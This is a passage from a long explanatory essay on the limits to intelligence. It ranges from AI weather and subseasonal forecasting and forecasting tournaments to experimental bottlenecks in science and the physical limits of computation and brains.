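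Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. The cause is harder to isolate here, because the one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast and its errors accumulate. In the artificial system, errors generally still grew slowly even with the shortest steps in networks given no data on the fast variables, so the missing data more likely caused the slow growth there.

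Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, could forecast with better starting data. They adjusted the data until the model's forecasts fitted the weather that actually followed. With the best adjustments, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. To fit more than about 14 days, the researchers had to store the starting data with more digits, because the necessary adjustments became too small to record otherwise.

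The researchers conclude that large weather patterns may be predictable for at least a month. But their adjustments to the starting data could also compensate for GraphCast's flaws. When they gave the same starting data to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the improvement therefore came from better estimates of the real atmosphere, but much of it was specific to GraphCast. No forecaster can use the method in real time, since it requires next month's weather as an input.

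Live competitions show what forecasters can do without that help. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the AI Weather Quest, in which teams forecast temperature, rainfall and air pressure three and four weeks ahead. The baseline is climatology, the range of weather that past records show for the place and time of year. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams took part in the first six months. Only five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first three months, and seven did in the next three. ECMWF later reported that more models beat climatology as the year went on.

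On the competition's scale, climatology scores zero and a perfect forecast scores one. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that won every category in the first season, which scored only 0.06 to 0.07 for rainfall. The method learns from a forecasting model's past errors and from recent weather, and it doubled the average score of ECMWF's own AI model in 2025, from 0.03 to about 0.06. The improvement needed no new kind of measurement, so even at this range forecasters had not used all the information they had.

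Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) write in *AIFS-SUBS* that the atmosphere loses the information in its starting state within about two to three weeks. Beyond that, forecasts depend mostly on slowly changing conditions such as sea temperatures, soil moisture and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of storms that travels east around the tropics. Their AI model predicted the cloud and rain part of this oscillation eight days further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based model. A forecaster may therefore know that a wet fortnight is likely without knowing which days will be wet.

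### Steering what nobody can predict

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos puts a low ceiling on how well any intelligence can do some tasks. People can be near the ceiling on a task because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because no intelligence could do it well. Long-range prediction of a chaotic system is a task of the second kind. Quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle, and chaos can amplify this uncertainty until it affects visible events. A superintelligence could still learn the statistics of some chaotic systems, as climate scientists do, but it could not predict their long-range behavior in detail.

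A companion post, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies the argument to a ball that bounces between round bumpers. Even atomic-scale measurements would not let anyone predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. Expert players still do very well, because they catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it, and avoid the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. One critic wrote that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, so the limit on prediction hardly affects their scores.

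A well-known result in control theory quantifies the difference. Suppose the error in a ball's position doubles with every bounce. To predict 100 bounces, a forecaster needs about 100 extra bits of precision before the ball moves, far more than physics allows. A player who can nudge the ball after each bounce needs to collect only slightly more than one new bit per bounce. Fast reactions can therefore replace precise forecasts. Fusion researchers use this principle to hold hot, turbulent gas in place with magnets that respond within a fraction of a second.

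According to a reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a chaotic system stops following its controller soon after contact ends. The controller also needs enough force to steer the system, and nobody has a practical way to push a hurricane off course. People can still build stronger houses or move away from the coast without knowing where a particular storm will land. The limits that Heninger and Johnson describe therefore matter most for an AI that only answers questions about the future.

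Another reply objects that the post combines two separate claims. It argues that a group of AIs equal to trillions of clever people, each working at 100 times human speed, could not forecast the weather a year ahead but could still far surpass humanity in other work. The objection is right, because a proof that chaos limits a particular forecast can't be used to estimate how much an agent could achieve by choosing plans that do not need that forecast.

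### Predicting people

Human lives are also hard to predict. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American children would be doing at age 15. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables for each. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in four other outcomes, such as eviction. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

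The teams' different methods produced similar predictions and many of the same mistakes, which suggests that the data were the main problem. These methods dated from 2017, however, and today's AI might do better. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why prediction had failed. They divided the error into two parts. Learning error arises because a model has too few examples to find the best rule, and a better learner could reduce it. The rest would remain even with the best possible rule for the survey's variables, because the survey lacks important facts or because events after age nine change a child's life.

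Some of this remaining error comes from missing facts rather than chance. A commenter on the pinball post gives the example of a tossed coin, which is random to a person but not to a robot that films it with a high-speed camera. Similarly, a survey that asked about a helpful neighbour might explain a child's unexpectedly good grades, but no questionnaire could have recorded a car accident that happened five years later. As far as physicists know, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random for every observer. For most human outcomes, nobody has worked out how much of the error comes from chance and how much from facts that someone could have collected.

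Better reasoning does help people forecast world events. In a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified a small group of "superforecasters". Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that this group predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away. Everyone could read the same news, so much of the difference must have come from how people searched for information and weighed it.

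AI has been catching up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares people and language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for difficulty. Models had already passed the general public. The institute projected that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

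An AI that matched the best human forecasters might still fall short of the best possible accuracy. If the available evidence supports a 70% chance of some event, the ideal forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No reasoner can expect a better score without more evidence. The lowest possible expected score on a set of questions depends on how uncertain each event really is, which nobody can observe directly. Forecasting tournaments can therefore show that a forecaster has beaten the previous record, but not how much further scores could improve.

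Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, though it is unclear whether this makes a whole person's choices unpredictable. Critics reply that human manipulators succeed without predicting anyone's exact thoughts. An advertiser, for example, only needs to know that a message will persuade some of the people who see it.

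### Marginal returns to intelligence

Scientists can obtain missing information by choosing what to measure, but they still have to wait for cells, patients and instruments to respond. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, human cells in a dish take about a day, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. A scientist who thought a thousand times faster would spend most of an experiment waiting for results.

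In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses an idea from economics to describe this problem. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves little. Amodei proposes asking how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task, and what else the task requires.

Amodei names five factors that can limit the value of intelligence. The outside world moves at its own speed, as in experiments on mice. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but few measurements for choosing between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, ethics and people's habits slow clinical trials and the use of new technology. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible. He expects intelligence to work around many of these obstacles over time, for example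 by developing cell tests that replace animal tests.

Amodei nevertheless thinks that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few inventions, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, have driven much of the field's progress, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. The argument is plausible, but the tenfold speedup is his judgement and has not been measured.

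The forecast depends heavily on changing the experiments themselves. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking, planning and paperwork and six on experiments and trials. If AI reduced the four years to zero, the project would still take six years, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole project, including experiments and trials, to finish in one year. AI research has similar waits because a training run must finish before anyone can learn from it. These waits add to the generation time, which is the time an AI system needs to help produce its improved successor.

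Choosing better drug candidates can save far more time than thinking faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies need an average of ten attempts for each success. If AI could pick candidates well enough for half of them to succeed, the average would fall to two, even if each trial took as long as before. Whether this is possible depends on how well AI can predict a drug's effects in people from existing data, and chemists often cannot tell what those effects will be until someone has taken the drug.

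### A discovery in existing databases

Some discoveries can be made from existing data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to recognize and cut the DNA of viruses. The agents worked for a total of almost 20,000 hours, about as long as a person works in ten years. Scientists had already collected the DNA, so the search could run as fast as the computers allowed.

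CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that the function of the CRISPR-like system was still unknown in early October. A DNA sequence can suggest what an enzyme does if the enzyme resembles a familiar one, but biologists usually have to make the enzyme and test it. They worked out the function of CRISPR in the same way. Japanese researchers noticed its strange repeated sequences in 1987. In 2005 several groups found that some of the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA in existing databases, which suggested a defence system. Experiments with infected bacteria confirmed this in 2007.

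The AI's contribution is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

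Whoever deserves the credit, the Copenhagen work shows that people could also make this discovery. The case is better evidence that databases contain overlooked findings than that AI can find things in them that human experts cannot. A search that takes 21 hours instead of months still matters, because public databases hold far more DNA than biologists have time to examine, but each promising find must then wait for laboratory testing.

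### How much faster experiments could become

The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that this queue will keep AI close to the level of a very clever person who knows everything that humanity knows, because copies of an AI can share what they learn but each must still wait for its own measurements. The argument supports a limit on how fast AI improves much better than a limit on how capable it eventually becomes. Knowledge that arrives slowly still accumulates, and a thousand laboratories can run different experiments at the same time.

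Good design can also reduce the number of tests, as it did with the 27 coins and the balance. Suppose exactly one of a million compounds blocks a harmful enzyme. Testing them one at a time could take a million tests. A chemist could instead number the compounds in binary, which takes 20 digits, and prepare a mixture for each digit from all the compounds with a 1 in that place. The 20 results give the active compound's number, and the chemist can run all the tests on the same afternoon. In practice, half a million compounds in one tube would dilute each other or react, so laboratories use much smaller mixtures.

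Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions in only six rounds, and the cost fell by 40%. Extra robots could have run more reactions in each round, but GPT-5 would still have needed the results of one round to plan the next.

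The clinical trials of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine show both effects. Scientists designed the vaccine in about two days in January 2020. The final trial began in July with 30,000 volunteers, and the first results came in November, after 95 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19. Ninety of the 95 had received the placebo. With ten times as many volunteers, 95 cases would have appeared much sooner. But the trial would still have taken about three months, because each volunteer needed two doses four weeks apart and the US regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

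Slow diseases are harder to study because a trial that waits to see whether a treatment for ageing extends life, for example, could take decades. Researchers would like to measure a substitute for survival, such as a chemical in the blood that predicts death, and old data can help them find one. UK Biobank collected blood from 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010, so an AI could compare those samples with the deaths that have occurred since. But a treatment that improves the predictor may not help people live longer. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. In 1989, a trial that counted deaths found that two of these drugs made patients more likely to die.

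## How physical law limits the speed, memory and energy use of any computer

Even an AI that has all the data it needs must use energy, time and space to process it. Four physical limits apply to every computer. Erasing information releases heat, changing a physical state takes a minimum amount of time, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, and no signal travels faster than light.

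### The heat from erasing a bit

Landauer's limit is the least energy that erasing one bit must release as heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM derived it in 1961:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An AA battery stores about 10,000 joules, enough to erase 3.5 × 10^24 bits at this limit.

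The limit exists because the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere else. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must release this much energy, but Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. AND loses information because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs.

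Physicists have tested Landauer's limit on several kinds of memory. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, used a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two neighbouring traps, representing 0 and 1. They erased the bit by moving the bead into the same trap wherever it started. Slower erasure released less heat, until the heat levelled off at the limit. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports that erasing bits stored in tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory, released heat consistent with the limit.

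In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) came close to the limit with a micro-mechanical device and measured how heat depends on the chance of error. In theory, an eraser that fails one time in ten can release as little as 53% of the usual minimum heat, because it has not fully reset the bit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes another test, in which Orlov and colleagues moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing information and measured much less heat than kT ln 2.

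Landauer's limit is lower for colder computers, but cooling them takes energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times Landauer's limit at −269 °C. The limit at that temperature is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator in a warm room would release about 72 joules of heat for every joule it removed from the memory, which exactly cancels the advantage. Real refrigerators release even more, and Amir notes that cooling considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

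### The time it takes to change a state

A computer cannot carry out an operation without changing some physical state. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit on how often a system can change from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart:

maximum changes per second = 2E/(πħ)

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A system with E = 1 joule can change state at most 6 × 10^33 times per second.

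In quantum mechanics, every energy has a matching frequency of oscillation, and higher energies oscillate faster. A system changes measurably only if it combines several energies, whose oscillations then move out of step. For an average energy E, the fastest change comes from an equal combination of zero energy and energy 2E. These two parts are half a cycle out of step after a time πħ/(2E), and the system is then in a completely different state.

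This maximum applies to a system that switches back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system passing through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, or 3 × 10^33 steps per second for each joule. Earlier limits used the spread of a system's energies instead of the average, so they allowed a system with little average energy but a very wide spread to run arbitrarily fast. Margolus and Levitin's proof ruled this out. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly.

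The Margolus–Levitin limit on a computer's speed depends on how much energy the computer contains, but the computer doesn't use up this energy. A pendulum needs energy to swing but keeps most of it for the next swing, and in principle a computer could reuse its energy in the same way. Landauer's limit on energy use depends instead on how much information the computer erases.

In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann derived an older speed limit by combining Einstein's E = mc² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It is usually given as mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. The Margolus–Levitin formula gives exactly four times as much for the same mass, but it counts changes of state, while Bremermann's limit applies to how fast a system can communicate bits. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle.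 The newer limit has a rigorous proof.

### How much information fits in a region

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981. For an object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the maximum number of bits is:

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy of the object's mass. A kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere (radius 6.2 centimetres) could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Doubling either the mass or the radius would double the limit.

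The argument uses entropy, which can be measured as the number of bits needed to specify an object's exact microscopic state. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the world outside, but the black hole gains energy, which raises its own entropy. Bekenstein imagined lowering the object to the edge of the hole before dropping it, so that the hole gained as little energy as possible. If the object had more entropy than his limit allows, total entropy would decrease.

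In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein restricts the limit to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. He shows that several proposed counterexamples leave out part of the energy. In one, by Don Page, a single photon could be in any of many nested metal shells. Adding shells gives the photon more possible states without giving it more energy. But each shell needs charged particles to keep the photon in, and once their mass is included, the system easily obeys the limit. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) concludes more cautiously that whether the limit holds depends on the system and on how one defines its entropy, energy and radius.

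Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the idea that the Bekenstein bound limits all information "folklore". They studied messages sent to an accelerating receiver with access to only part of space. Ordinary bits and their quantum counterparts, qubits, obeyed the bound. "Zero-bits", a weaker resource for certain quantum tasks, could exceed it unless the sender's energy and space were also restricted. Their objection therefore matters more for exotic quantum communication than for computer memory.

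Where gravity is strong, physicists use another limit, about 10^69 bits per square metre of a region's surface. For the one-litre sphere, this limit is 7 × 10^67 bits. Only a black hole could hold that much, and one that size would have seven times the mass of the Earth.

### The delay across a machine

No signal can travel faster than light, so a signal needs at least 0.33 nanoseconds to cross a computer 10 centimetres wide. Doubling the computer's length, width and height makes room for eight times as many components but doubles this minimum delay, or latency. A computer the size of the Earth could hold an enormous amount of information, but a signal would need at least 42 milliseconds to cross it.

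Signal delay between the parts of a computer hardly matters if the parts can work separately, as when a million copies of a program each read a different book. It matters much more when every step needs results from distant parts of the machine. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes a 1988 result by David Fisher that limits how much parallel work can help. If a computer has to deliver an answer after t steps, only components close enough for their signals to arrive in time can contribute, and in three dimensions their number grows as t³. Each performs at most t operations, so at most about t⁴ operations can affect the answer.

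A calculation that needs at least 10^24 operations therefore takes at least about a million steps in a three-dimensional computer, even with unlimited components. On a flat chip the number of useful operations grows only as t³, so the minimum is about 100 million steps. These figures ignore constant factors, which depend on how large the components are and how fast their signals travel.

### The one-kilogram "ultimate laptop"

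Lloyd combined these limits to calculate the most that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a 21-megaton nuclear bomb releases. If all this energy went into computing, the Margolus–Levitin formula would allow 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The number of processors does not change this total. *Computational capacity of the universe* explains that if N logic gates share the energy equally, each runs N times more slowly than one gate with all of it.

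To estimate the memory, Lloyd calculated how many states the energy could take if it all became radiation in a one-litre box. The result is 2.1 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of about 590 million kelvins. He left out some kinds of particle, and including them would raise the figure slightly. Bekenstein's limit is far higher, at 1.6 × 10^42 bits, but among known objects only black holes reach it.

Each bit in this laptop could change about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second, or more than eight billion times while light crossed from one side to the other. Most of its work would therefore have to be parallel. Compressing the laptop would shorten the crossing time. At the extreme, it would become a black hole much smaller than a proton, with the same speed but only 3.8 × 10^16 bits of memory, or about five petabytes. It would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Physicists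 do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether anyone could program a black hole and read its output.

The calculation gives an upper bound but doesn't show how to build such a machine. Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and no known material could contain that memory or control its states. In an ordinary computer, almost all the energy is in the mass of its atoms and isn't used for computation.

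He also estimated the speed of a computer whose matter stays solid. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. The total would be 10^40 operations per second, more than ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Moving data in and out would also be slow. At 10^12 bits per second, reading just 10^23 bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

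### Errors and cooling

Even a computer that never erases its results has to correct errors. To repair a bit that has flipped by accident, it must identify the error and then erase the record of it, which releases heat. The ultimate laptop could shed that heat only by radiating it from its surface. At the laptop's temperature, Lloyd's figures allow this radiation to carry away about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so the laptop could tolerate roughly one error in every ten billion operations.

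Removing even that many errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's power output. The laptop would radiate away the energy equivalent of its mass in less than a nanosecond and would need an equally powerful supply to replace it. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run below the speed limit.

Cooling is an even tighter constraint at room temperature. A one-litre computer that can shed one kilowatt of heat, about the output of a small electric heater, can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second at Landauer's limit. If every operation erased one bit, this would also be its maximum number of operations per second, 27 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. To reach 10^40 operations per second with the same cooling, it could erase only one bit in every 3 × 10^16 operations, including bits erased to correct errors.

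Larger computers are harder to cool. Doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each square centimetre of surface has to carry away twice as much heat if the components are packed as densely and run at the same power. Designers can spread the components out and pump coolant between them, but that increases latency.

### Computing without erasing

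Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing information. Each operation must produce a different output for each input, so the computer can run it backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the first two bits don't change, running the gate again restores the original third bit.

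Toffoli gates can carry out any calculation, but they leave intermediate results that fill the memory, and simply erasing these would release the heat that the method was meant to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear them. The computer works out the answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the working memory is blank again. This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold all the intermediate results. Other versions need less memory but repeat more of the calculation.

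Reversible circuits save energy in practice by charging their components slowly. A chip represents a bit by the voltage on a small component that stores charge. If V is the voltage and C is the component's capacitance, meaning how much charge it stores per volt, a conventional circuit wastes about ½CV² each time it charges or discharges the component. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and later returns most of the energy to the power supply. If R is the circuit's resistance and t is the time taken to change the voltage, each change wastes about:

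CV² × RC/t

This formula holds when t is much longer than RC. Doubling t halves the energy lost. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, likewise describes a roughly one-for-one trade between speed and energy.

If a designer makes every component ten times slower, each operation wastes a tenth as much energy, so each component produces a hundredth as much heat per second. The same cooling system can then cool 100 times as many components, which together do ten times as much work. This estimate leaves out leakage, the current that escapes even when nothing switches. The gain also requires 100 times the hardware and a task that divides into many parallel parts. Reversible circuits need extra components too, because they must store inputs and intermediate results until they can reverse the steps that produced them.

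*RENESIS* also explains why reversible logic could help long before chips approach Landauer's limit. An adiabatic circuit can recover the charge that represents a bit only if it can reverse the step that set the bit. If it erases the bit instead, it loses the switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2.

### Reversible hardware by 2026

In 1984, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended reversible logic as a way to save energy. About a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). These chips draw about as much power as conventional ones but return most of it to a special power supply, so the overall saving depends heavily on how efficient that supply is.

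Vaire, a company founded in London, has built one of the most recent reversible chips. Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that early component tests pointed to halving the electricity needed for many computations. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's Ice River chip, tested in August 2025, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple capacitor array. If these are ratios of conventional to actual energy use, they correspond to savings of 29% and 44%.

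The chip ran at 500 megahertz, so useful energy recovery does not require extremely slow circuits. But its logic was very simple. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had put most of its effort into the part that recycles energy and kept the logic to adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as a proof of concept. Nobody has yet shown a reversible processor that competes with ordinary AI chips.

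Superconducting circuits waste much less energy per switch. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 circuit for adding 8-bit numbers that released 24kT per junction (a superconducting switch), about 35 times Landauer's limit at the circuit's own temperature, not counting the energy used for refrigeration. Markov wrote in 2014 that other superconducting circuits had gone below the limit at 4 K but apparently did not scale to large sizes.

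### What counts as an operation

The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 counts elementary changes of state, which are much smaller than the operations in most measures of computing power. A single FLOP usually takes hundreds or thousands of elementary logic operations.

*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) raises a deeper objection by challenging physicists' assumption that every logic operation must move the computer into a completely different state. Jordan designed a quantum system that carries out any number of operations while passing through only about three completely different states. The system starts in a combination of many different moments in the calculation, and each operation shifts this combination only slightly, like a train many kilometres long moving a short way along its track. The exact time of each operation is uncertain, but the order is fixed, so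 the answer is still correct.

The Margolus–Levitin theorem remains true, but it does not by itself limit the number of logic operations per second. Jordan doubts that speed can be unlimited and suggests that a limit would follow from further assumptions about how densely a computer can pack its bits and how fast signals travel. For instance, light needs about 7 × 10^−19 seconds to cross the 0.2 nanometres between neighbouring atoms. If every operation had to wait for a signal between neighbours, 10^25 atoms could perform roughly 10^43 operations per second. This is well below the ultimate laptop's speed but above Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. It is unclear whether Jordan's system could work with imperfect components and noise.

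Markov objects on more practical grounds that the energy limits are too loose to affect real computers, because heat, wiring and manufacturing become obstacles much sooner. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been awkward to cool. Adding transistors does not help if the chip cannot power them all at once, and moving signals along wires takes a growing share of the time and energy.

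Practical limits can also be weaker than they look. Chipmakers print patterns on silicon with light, and a standard optical formula implied that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not produce details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Markov describes how manufacturers used the same light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips by distorting the pattern so that the blurred image came out right. The formula was correct but did not cover this method, just as Landauer's limit does not cover computers that erase no information.

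Quantum computers are subject to these limits too. The Margolus–Levitin limit comes from quantum mechanics, and Margolus and Levitin point out that quantum computers also generally pass through a series of almost completely different states. Lloyd notes that some small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy used for each flip allows. A quantum computer can solve certain problems in fewer operations than a conventional one, but each operation still takes energy and time.

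None of these limits measures how useful an operation is. Suppose the wedding organizer from the 3-SAT example has 400 guests. Trying all 2^400 arrangements, at one operation each, would take the ultimate laptop about 5 × 10^69 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The best methods known before 2026 need about 1.307^400 steps, which the same laptop could finish in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

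## How far measured brains and chips are from the physical limits

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Its parts are slow compared with those of a computer. A neuron, or nerve cell, sends at most a few hundred electrical pulses, or spikes, per second, while a chip's clock ticks billions of times per second. Spikes travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. The brain makes up for this slowness by having nearly 90 billion neurons work in parallel. They are connected by 100 trillion or more synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes signals to another.

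### How much a brain computes

Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can, given the right software. He mainly estimates this by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

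Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain vary widely because neuroscientists disagree about which details matter. A computer would need at least 10^17 FLOP/s if it had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived. It might need less if it could exploit redundancy, since many neurons seem to carry the same signal, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. In one study, about ten variables captured most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

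Carlsmith uses a chip to show how counting parts can mislead. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s it actually performs.

Carlsmith also compares the brain with software that does part of its work. A neural network that labels ten photographs per second with roughly human accuracy needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle scenario, a network that fully matched human vision at this task would need 100 times as much, and the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. The whole brain would then perform the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. This agrees with the estimate from the synapse count, but Carlsmith made up the percentages and puts little weight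 on the result. He also suggests that the fraction of the brain's work done by such a network may not be well defined.

All these figures are estimates of what would be enough for a computer, and the most efficient software might need much less. For example, a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head uses a huge number of spikes to do what a chip can do in one operation.

### Why neurons cannot shrink or speed up much

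Smaller neurons could sit closer together and exchange signals sooner, but noise limits how small they can be. Neurons produce spikes by opening and closing ion channels, which are protein valves in the cell's surface. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that random heat vibrations can flip a channel open. A neuron therefore relies on many channels acting together, and a thinner nerve fibre has room for fewer of them. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that fibres become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already send about six accidental spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Stiffer channels would be more reliable, but opening them would take more energy.

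Faster signals also require more energy. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its spikes only about 40% faster. The brain already uses 20% of a resting person's energy, although it makes up only 2% of body weight. Communication accounts for about 80% of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

As brains get bigger, the fibres that connect neurons take up a growing share of the volume, and signals take longer to cross. In most mammals the neurons also get larger. Primates are an exception, which helps explain how people fit so many neurons into 1.4 kilograms. A rodent with the same number would need a 45-kilogram brain.

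Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on what brains can do. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have similar basic circuits for tasks such as vision and smell, which may mean that evolution has little room left to improve them. Even if Roth is right, the argument applies only to brains made of neurons, because evolution had to work with living cells and could not replace a nerve fibre with a copper wire.

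### Ten bits per second

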